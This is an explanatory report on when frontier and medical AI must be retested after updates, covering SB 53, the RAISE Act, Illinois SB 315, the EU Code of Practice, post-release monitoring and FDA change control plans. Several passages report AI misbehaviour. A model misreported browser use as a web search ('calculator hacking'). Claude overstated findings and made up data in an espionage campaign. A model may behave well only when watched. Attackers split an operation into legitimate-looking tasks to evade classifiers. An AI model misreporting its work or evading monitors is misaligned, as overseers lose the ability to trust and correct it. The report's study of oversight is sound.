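California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

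SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. Instead, it requires large developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore writes and applies its own criteria, but California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

The duty is also to disclose assessments rather than to run any particular test. If a company's framework requires only a quick benchmark after an update, the company can comply by running it and publishing a summary.

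The choice to let each company define a substantial change was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. A fixed legal definition could go out of date quickly, and comparing several companies' definitions may help legislators write a better one. In the meantime, two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

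SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Neither duty depends on a change to a model. Where the law relies on a company's own framework to decide when to test again, it has the same weakness as California's.

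Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and are required whether or not the developer thinks anything important has changed.

That removes one of the developer's choices, but a year is a long time between checks. Auditing a developer is also different from retesting each of its models, so an auditor who finds that a company followed a weak framework might not discover that a model had become more dangerous.

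### Three changes compared

The table sets out the main trigger in each set of rules.

| Rules | Trigger | Who judges | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Substantial modification | Provider, subject to supervision | New conformity assessment | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Code, lighter tests | Points the signatory chooses | Signatory | Light evaluation | Set in its framework |
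| Code, full reassessment | Grounds to think the risk justification no longer holds | Signatory, subject to supervision | Full assessment and updated report | Before release for its own changes, otherwise a "reasonable" time |
| Code, regular update | Six months, for the most capable models | Fixed date, with exceptions | Full assessment and updated report | Every six months |
| Guidelines, outside modifiers | More than a third of original training compute | Modifier, subject to supervision | Provider's duties | Notice within two weeks if the model has systemic risk |
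| California, SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Developer, by its published criteria | Transparency report | By deployment |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer; critical incident | Developer | Safety framework; incident report | From January 2027; 72 hours for incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | One year | Independent auditor | Audit of the developer | From 2028 |

Suppose the maker of the coding model has signed the Code, sells the model in Europe and California, and is large enough for all three state laws to apply. Finding flaws in software is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the conformity assessment rules don't apply.

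**A third party publishes a better scaffold** that helps the model carry out much longer attacks. The scaffold's author did no training, so they do not become a provider. Under California law, the developer probably has nothing new to report because it has not modified its model. Only the Code clearly applies, because the scaffold may change how people use the model and show that the earlier tests were inaccurate. The developer has a reasonable time to reassess, starting when it learns of the scaffold.

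The release assessment should already have covered some improvements in scaffolds, the software built around a model. Signatories are supposed to consider the scaffolds that others may foreseeably build, and to draw out the model's capabilities as well as likely attackers could. A developer that left enough margin for better scaffolds may not need a new assessment, but it does need one if a new scaffold raises the model's capabilities beyond that margin.

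**The developer rewrites the system prompt.** A small change in tone would require nothing, but if the new prompt makes the model much more willing to help with attacks, the developer must complete a full reassessment before using it. The Model Report includes the system prompt, so the EU's AI Office can at least see what the developer assessed. In California, whether the developer must test again depends on the company's own definition of a substantial modification.

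Developers can also use a prompt to fix a problem quickly, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's instructions within hours to make GPT-4o less sycophantic. A change that only reduces risk doesn't undermine the case for the model's safety, so the Code would not require weeks of testing first. Once the high-risk rules apply, however, a new prompt that affected the accuracy of the applicant-ranking firm's rankings could be a substantial modification, unless the firm had planned for it.

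**The developer allows ten times as much inference compute.** The Code lists this kind of change as a possible trigger point and as a ground for full reassessment. A tenfold increase could easily be material, judging by how much AISI's time-horizon estimate rose with a larger token limit. The developer would have to finish the reassessment before raising the limit, unless its release tests had already used the larger budget. The one-third rule does not apply, and California's rule again depends on the developer's definition.

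If customers buy ten times as many attempts because the price has fallen, the developer has no update to assess in advance. It could still have grounds to reassess the model under the Code if it noticed people using the model in a materially different way.

### A proposal for clearer triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with observable ones. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

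- A capability trigger applies when a model's score on a set of benchmarks moves past a threshold, its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or it gains a dangerous ability it did not have before. The developer must then evaluate it again in full.
- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a set amount, even if nobody knows why. The developer must update its documentation.
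- A component trigger applies when the developer changes the system prompt, filters, search tools, routing, tool access, inference budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The developer must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

Under this scheme, the maker of the coding model would have to disclose the rewritten prompt and the larger inference budget, even if it considered both harmless. That would help outside testers, who now often don't know that there is anything new to test. The third party's scaffold would still not set off a component trigger, because the developer hasn't changed its own service.

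The main objection is that developers would optimise for the tests. A company that knows which benchmarks can trigger a full evaluation has a reason to keep those scores steady while the model improves elsewhere. It could also train the model to give consistent answers to the prompts used to detect drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the benchmarks regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret prompts, but accept that this would only reduce the problem.

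This objection applies less to component triggers, because they depend on what the developer did rather than on how the model scored. But a company that changes its product several times a week would produce a long log, and someone would have to decide which entries needed a test.

A capability trigger also needs a rule for when to run the benchmark, because a developer can't tell that a score has crossed the threshold until it has run it. A benchmark run with the developer's usual scaffold and token limit won't show a gain that appears only with a better scaffold or a higher token limit.

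Abraham and Bucknall do not set the thresholds and present their scheme as a starting point. They expect developers to resist it because it would raise costs and limit their freedom to make quick changes. But they point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules of this kind. The scheme is designed for hosted models, where one company controls what users get, and they leave its extension to open-weight models to future work.

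## What can monitoring after release detect, and what does it miss?

A duty to test again helps only if somebody notices that something has changed. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a developer has to respond to an outsider's better scaffold only once the developer learns of it. Developers learn of such changes mainly through post-market monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence about a product after it is released.

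Monitoring covers real use, which no release test does. Customers bring their own documents, tools and scaffolds, and some try hard to get round the safeguards. Real use also involves far more interactions than a release test, so behaviour too rare to show up in the test can occur many times, although the developer still has to find those cases.

### What companies must collect

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

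The firm that sells applicant-ranking software would need employers to share the software's rankings. It could then notice that older applicants had begun ranking lower after an alias switched to a new snapshot, even if nobody had told the firm about the switch.

The monitoring duty in Article 72 does not cover sensitive operational data from law-enforcement agencies, so a company that sells to the police may know little about some of the most serious uses of its product. The article also doesn't require providers to publish what they collect. The Commission must issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to the listed uses.

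For the most capable general-purpose models, Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to gather information about a model's capabilities, tendencies, means of acting and effects. They use this information to judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether their Model Report needs an update. The European Commission lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories must take the list into account but can choose among the methods.

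Signatories have less choice about outside evaluators. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of them free access to the model's most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where it exists. It may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The signatory still sets the selection criteria, and it doesn't have to give this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

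### When companies must report an incident

Incident reports have fixed deadlines. The table lists the deadlines from the Code, the European Commission's *Article 73* page on high-risk systems, and the two American state laws that set such deadlines.

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | National authority where the incident occurred |
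| Code of Practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases |

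The deadlines also start at different points. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A developer therefore can't delay New York's deadline by waiting to finish its investigation.

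Most of these duties depend on harm. California's SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and another is death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, can occur before anyone is hurt. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's definition is very similar.

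Suppose a researcher shows at a conference that a new scaffold lets the coding model complete a 20-hour attack on a test network. The demonstration shows something important about what the model can do, but it isn't a reportable incident in either state because nobody has been harmed.

The public will also learn little from the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. New York's first summary is due in January 2028. These summaries could show that incidents are becoming more common, but another developer probably won't learn from them which scaffold to test against.

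In the EU, Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action. During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The rule is sensible for hosted systems, where a quick fix could overwrite the configuration that caused the harm.

### How well developed are the methods?

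The laws require monitoring, but there is no agreement yet on how to do it well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. More than 200 people from government, companies, universities and civil society took part. The report concludes that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all still at an early stage.

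Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operations: whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure.
- Human factors: how people and the system affect each other.
- Security: whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system.
- Compliance: whether the system follows laws and other rules.
- Large-scale impacts: how the system affects society more widely.

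A drop in the coding model's accuracy is a functionality problem, and a new way to get around its refusals is a security problem. A company could have excellent monitoring for one and almost none for the other, so readers learn little if it says only that it monitors its models.

Workshop participants asked who should monitor models, how often, and how to set baselines for normal performance. They also wanted thresholds for how large a change should prompt action. A further question, from one of the reviewed papers, is when developers should stop re-evaluating a model. The project collected opinions and published work and did not measure how often monitoring fails. Its literature search ended in June 2025, and practice at the largest companies may have improved since.

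### What each method can reveal

Usage logs are the best source on how people use a hosted model. They might show that customers have begun to run the coding model for hours instead of minutes, or that many requests now arrive with the same unfamiliar instructions, which could mean that a new scaffold has become popular. They can also reveal changes in the model's behaviour. Cursor was tracking how often its model edited code, which is how it noticed that the model had begun to avoid risky edits.

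Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers use software such as Anthropic's Clio to group and summarise them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from Clio's makers that it can't definitively determine what a user intended. This is a serious limit in computer security, where a program's owner and an intruder may make the same request.

Automated classifiers check requests and answers for signs of known kinds of misuse. If the model suddenly starts answering more dangerous requests, users could have found a new way round its refusals. Classifiers are much less likely to recognise a kind of misuse that their makers didn't expect.

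Classifiers also produce many false alarms. Suppose one in 100,000 conversations is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. At two minutes each, checking all the alarms would take one person more than 80 working weeks. Investigators can reduce the work by concentrating on accounts that set off many alarms, but they are then more likely to miss an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts.

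Companies combine classifiers with human investigation. Anthropic used both to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded from these accounts that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning what they build around the model, rather than in technical skill. It updated its classifiers as a result. The figure of 832 counts only the accounts Anthropic found, so it doesn't show how many it missed.

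User reports are good for finding problems that annoy people, such as a model that has become slower, ruder or worse at following instructions. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Users are less likely to complain about behaviour they enjoy, and some users' ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. An attacker who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to tell the developer.

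Incident databases collect cases from many companies, so they can reveal patterns that no single developer would see. Under the Code, signatories must check these databases along with police reports, news stories, social media posts and research papers. But workshop participants thought that incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage, and each database uses its own criteria. A harm that affects thousands of people slightly may never appear as an incident. An entry that names only ChatGPT doesn't identify the snapshot involved.

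Outside researchers can find a capability before anyone misuses it. If they have a version of the coding model without refusals, they can run it with newly published scaffolds and measure what it can now do. This is the most direct way to check whether a release test is out of date. However, one workshop participant complained that third-party evaluations are often one-off events. The Code requires access to models, but access doesn't guarantee that anyone has the money or time to keep testing them.

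The developer can also repeat its own evaluations on the live system. If the settings stay the same, the results can show that the served model or its filters have changed, as outside drift detectors can. They won't show how much a better scaffold adds, because the scaffold is one of the settings kept the same. To measure that, the developer has to improve its test set-up as outsiders' methods improve. It also has to keep running the old set-up to tell whether a higher score comes from the model or from the test.

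### Seeing misuse and discovering a capability

Except for outside research and repeated evaluation, these methods mostly show what people have already done with a model. A little notation shows why that can be a poor guide to what the model can do. If people make *n* attempts at some harmful task, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and monitoring spots a success with probability *d*, the expected number of successes it finds is

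$$n \times p \times d.$$

A capability test tries to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed with the model's help. Monitoring counts only the successful attacks that the company detects, and that count also depends on how many people attempt attacks and how good the detection is. A company that sees no successful attacks may therefore have a harmless model, few attackers or poor detection.

Suppose a new scaffold raises the coding model's chance of completing an attack from 0.1% to 10%. Until somebody uses the scaffold against a real target, the logs will contain no successes. If attackers then make 200 attempts, about twenty will succeed, and the developer will find about ten of those if monitoring detects half.

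Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built its own framework around Claude Code and targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

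The framework divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and the people running it claimed to be doing defensive security testing. A classifier that judged each request separately could easily have missed the operation. According to Anthropic, the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

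Monitoring detected a scaffold that outsiders had built in private, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic could cut off access because it hosted the model, and it also learned something specific to add to its safeguards.

A release test might have found at least part of this capability. The group's framework combined mostly ordinary open-source tools in a new way, so a well-funded tester could have built something similar. The case also doesn't show that Claude could run such operations reliably. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results.

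Whether a similar attack today would need to be reported probably depends on which rules apply. The Code calls for an initial report within five days when a serious cybersecurity breach involves a signatory's model. California's definition probably wouldn't cover such an attack unless somebody died or the damage was enormous.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. Other developers can use such reports to look for the same patterns in their own logs. The reports can't show how much misuse goes undetected, because they include only cases that the company found.

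### Replaying real conversations before an update

A developer can also use past conversations to predict how a new model will behave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which works as follows:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Delete the current model's answer and have the new model write one in its place.
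3. Check the new answers for unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and count how often each kind occurs.
4. Release the model and compare the forecast with the rates in real traffic.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. It recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking before release. The evidence from earlier models is weaker because OpenAI compared predicted and actual behaviour afterwards, when the outcome was already available.

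The forecasts' median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly tenfold, so the forecast could be 1 or 100. When a behaviour's rate changed substantially with a new model, the method beat both OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts and the assumption that the rate would stay the same.

It also detected a new problem that OpenAI called calculator hacking, in which a model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search. OpenAI says an automated search of simulated conversations would have found this before release. This was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, so there is only one example for judging how well the method finds unexpected problems.

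These simulations are hard for models to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all conventional tests. This removes much of the worry that a model is behaving well only because it has detected a test.

Most of the largest errors came from imperfect copies of the working environment. Copying the environment is especially hard for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that could cause damage if repeated on live systems. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original files and records of earlier calls. It tested this on 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. A model used to distinguish simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance.

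OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit could still appear almost 50 times in ten million messages. A sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI accepts that it still needs adversarial testing for rare but severe harms.

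The method covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and these users may differ from those who refuse. It usually simulates one answer rather than a whole conversation. Finding some kinds of misbehaviour depends on reading the model's reasoning, which might be less legible in future models.

When release tests are out of date, the biggest limitation of replaying old conversations is that they reflect how people used the old product. OpenAI warns that they may be a poor guide after a major product change or the release of a new tool. A replay also predicts a model's ordinary behaviour and doesn't draw out its best performance, so it is much better suited to checking whether an update has made the model more sycophantic than to finding out what a new scaffold lets an attacker do.

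Within those limits, it could make re-testing after updates much more practical. Once a company has built the system, a wider check mostly takes more computation, whereas a full capability assessment takes weeks of experts' time. Outsiders can run a less accurate version using public data. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data.

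### Where developers can't look

Developers have no logs of what people do with downloaded weights. They can search public forums, code repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, as the Code suggests, but someone who runs a model privately may leave none. If the espionage group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have had no requests to examine or accounts to ban. Anthropic acknowledges that its report on the group has a similar limit, because the company could see only the group's use of Claude.

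The information needed to monitor a hosted model is often divided between companies. For example, a developer may license its model to a cloud host, which sells access to a software firm, which builds a product for hospitals. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each company in such a chain has only part of the information, and that a developer may not know how people use its model unless the companies further down tell it. Similarly, an employer may not know how its employees use AI models through personal accounts at work.

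Some business customers pay for an agreement that the developer will not keep their conversations. A classifier may still be able to check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't later search the conversations for a pattern they have just learned to recognise, and Deployment Simulation can't replay them. The developer may see nothing if the host runs the model on hardware that keeps the data encrypted even from the host, or if a customer runs it on a network with no outside connection.

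Customers often have good reasons for such arrangements. Hospitals and law firms must keep information confidential, and people discuss their health and relationships with chatbots. Aggregated summaries protect privacy better than letting staff read individual conversations, but a summary of a million conversations may leave out the five that matter. Even with names removed, the times and details of someone's activity can identify them.

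A model could also hide its own behaviour. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that a model might cooperate when it expects to be watched and pursue other aims when it doesn't. Realistic simulations help with models that behave well only in tests, but they don't solve this problem, because a model may know that its developer also monitors real use.

Even when developers can monitor a model, they need people who can interpret what they find. Workshop participants said it was hard to hire experts and train existing staff, and one warned that too few experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence". People also can't read the output of a fast-growing service quickly enough to keep up, so companies increasingly use AI models as monitors, which people then have to check too. Large developers have far more money for this than a hospital or a small software firm, but METR came to think that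 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

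## How well do the change rules for medical AI devices work?

Medical regulators have more experience than anyone else with AI that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI medical device for sale in 1995 and had authorised more than 1,500 by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing such devices. Most analyse medical images.

### The basic rule and the change plan

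Nearly all AI medical devices are cleared through FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company generally needs a new submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. It can make smaller changes without one if it records them.

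Retraining an algorithm to make it more accurate can easily count as significant, so a company that wanted to retrain every few months would need a steady stream of submissions. A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The maker describes its future changes in advance, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

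- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without asking FDA again. If the maker departs from the plan, it will probably need a new submission, and FDA can have the device seized if the maker sells it without one. FDA wants plans to contain only a few specific, testable changes, and the device has to keep its intended use. The EU has a similar exemption for planned changes, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail makers must give about them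 in advance.

### Retraining an X-ray reader

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves the likely cases up the radiologist's queue. FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the software detects 85% of misplaced tubes when FDA clears it, and the plan allows the maker to retrain it to detect 92%. The plan also allows the maker to extend the software to more types of X-ray machine.

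The maker collects new X-rays as the protocol prescribes, retrains the software and tests it on images that were not used in training. If the software reaches 92% with the required confidence, and performs as well on the new machines as on the old ones, the maker updates the label, records the change and releases the retrained version.

The maker would need a new submission if it used the same images to teach the software to spot a collapsed lung, even if the software did this just as accurately, because the plan covered only feeding tubes. A planned change also needs a new submission if the maker can't follow the protocol for making it. In FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the maker retrains the software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

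FDA's example of a patient monitor is closer to what happens with general-purpose models. The maker retrains the monitor to detect a crisis more reliably and finds that it can now also predict one. FDA requires a new submission because the maker wants to add this ability to the device's stated uses. That trigger makes sense for a monitor, since doctors rely on the label, but a chatbot's ability to help with an attack matters even if its developer never advertises it.

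### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from CT scans. Its maker, IMVARIA, developed a second version under a change plan. The new version also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as input, and reverts to the old version if any of these is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), who include IMVARIA staff, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients.

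The plan required the new version to be "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin. If *p* is the share of patients a version classifies correctly and *δ* is the margin, the test is

$$\text{lower confidence limit of }(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}) > -\delta.$$

The margin was 10 percentage points, and the maker applied the test separately to patients with and without the disease. The new version detected the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, compared with 34 for the old version, a gain of 3.6 points with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 9.1. It correctly cleared 191 of the 217 patients without the disease, up from 188. The new version easily passed in both groups, although the improvements are small enough to be due to chance.

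A 10-point margin is generous for software that finds fewer than half of the cases. With a confidence interval of similar width, an update that found four fewer of the 83 patients could probably have passed too. The plan limited this risk by also requiring the new version to meet the original targets for overall accuracy. Comparing each update with the version FDA authorised, as the maker did here, also prevents small declines from accumulating over successive updates. Similarly, when a company bases a new device on an existing one, FDA requires it to compare the new device with the version originally cleared, not a version later changed under the existing device's plan.

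Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise, but it can't show whether the software still suits today's patients. The records came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that a comparison like this is far more efficient than a new clinical study for each revision, and that under the older rules an improvement could take years to reach patients. They have a commercial interest in this argument, but it is reasonable for a maker's own updates when the device's purpose stays the same and the maker can test against confirmed diagnoses.

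### How many devices have plans?

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Another study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, counted 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%).

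These counts are hard to reconcile, perhaps partly because FDA's own records are inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed data up to April 2026 and identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans. For nine of them, FDA's public database did not match the device's own summary. The review also found that use of the plans is growing, since 22 of the 34 devices were cleared in 2025.

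Dabek and colleagues consider the low use of plans a missed opportunity and don't know why makers don't use them more. The low use also means there is little evidence on whether plans make devices safer. None of these studies compared the later performance of devices with and without plans.

Outsiders can see only part of what the plans contain. In Dabek and colleagues' study, about 72% of the public summaries covered all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. In the radiology review, the public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or the drop in performance that would prompt retraining. The confidential plans may include both, but a hospital choosing between two devices can't check.

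### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

Recalls tend to come early, even after allowing for the fact that many AI devices are too new to have had late ones. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year and 8.2% within five. The first year therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the five-year total, compared with about one-fifth if the risk were steady.

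Problems that appear this soon were probably often present at release. The reasons makers gave for the recalls support this. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 recalls, three other categories, including lost functions and physical hazards, account for 71, and changes after release account for only two. The true number for changes after release could be higher, because a faulty update that caused wrong readings might count as a measurement error, and the study left out software fixes that the maker did not label as recalls.

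Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found similar figures in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Of 903 devices, 43 were recalled, typically after 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but the effect was smaller and uncertain after adjustment for other differences between the devices. Product type mattered more, since 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware were recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Recall totals for "AI devices" therefore include many problems that may have little to do with a trained model.

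*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that AI devices had lower rates of recalls and reported adverse events than other 510(k) devices. These lower rates would suggest that AI devices are safer if the reports were reliable.

### Would anyone notice a gradual decline?

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 such reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices. The makers of those devices may have been more diligent about reporting, so the figure doesn't show that their devices were the worst.

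The reports also lacked basic details, more often than those for medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices (%) | All devices (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Where the event happened | 100 | 90.1 |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73 | 43 |
| Date of the event | 32 | 21.9 |
| Reporter's occupation | 30 | 12.7 |

The missing locations are a particular problem for AI, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Even complete reports would be a poor way to find a gradual decline. A model that has become less accurate is still working as designed, so the decline doesn't fit FDA's idea of a malfunction, and no single error reveals it. If the feeding-tube software dropped from detecting 92% of misplaced tubes to 84%, it would miss about eight a year instead of four in a hospital with 50 misplaced tubes a year. The radiologist would still read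 those X-rays, but later, and would have little reason to report any of them.

A device's detection rate can fall without any change to its software. Fibresolve found only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung function. Suppose it finds 12% of those cases and 50% of the rest. If a hospital starts scanning people earlier, and the share of cases with well-preserved lung function rises from 20% to 40%, the overall detection rate would fall from about 42% to 35%.

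Fibresolve's first version did worse on later patients than in its original validation. It detected 67% of cases in the developer's validation data but 41% among the 300 patients in the later study. Some of those patients had thick-slice or other scans that the software was not mainly intended for. On suitable scans it detected 55% of cases, but there were only 40 of them, so the difference from 67% could be chance. The share of patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared changed less, from 90% in the validation data to 87% in the later study.

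The gap would have been harder to see in everyday use than in that later research study. The researchers had surgical tissue to confirm the diagnosis in about 95% of patients, and the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. A hospital monitoring the software would typically have to wait about seven months for a confirmed diagnosis, and might never get one for patients who avoid a biopsy.

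Therefore, nobody knows how often the performance of AI devices declines after deployment. The FDA's database is not designed to detect such declines, and the low number of reported problems is weak evidence that they are rare.

### What carries over to general-purpose models?

An AI developer could use a similar plan for its routine updates. The maker of the coding model might specify that it can release a monthly fine-tuned version if that version refuses at least as many of a fixed set of harmful requests as the last fully assessed version, and scores no more than five points higher on a set of hacking tasks. A version that fails either test would need a full assessment. The developer could also state in the plan when it will go back to an earlier version, which FDA already asks device makers to consider.

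Outside review would make such a plan more than a company policy. The FDA reviews the pass marks before the maker uses them, while California lets each developer decide what counts as a substantial modification. A regulator would need enough expertise to reject a plan with lenient tests or vague descriptions.

The tests would have to change, because a non-inferiority test only checks that a device has not become much worse. A developer worried about hacking also has to check that its model has not become much better at hacking, which is harder to establish because a low score may just reflect a weak test set-up.

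A device also has a stated purpose, which the maker uses to decide what to test and FDA uses to judge when a change goes too far. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit. FDA is already facing a version of this problem with devices built on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not set policy. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, FDA says in the paper that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

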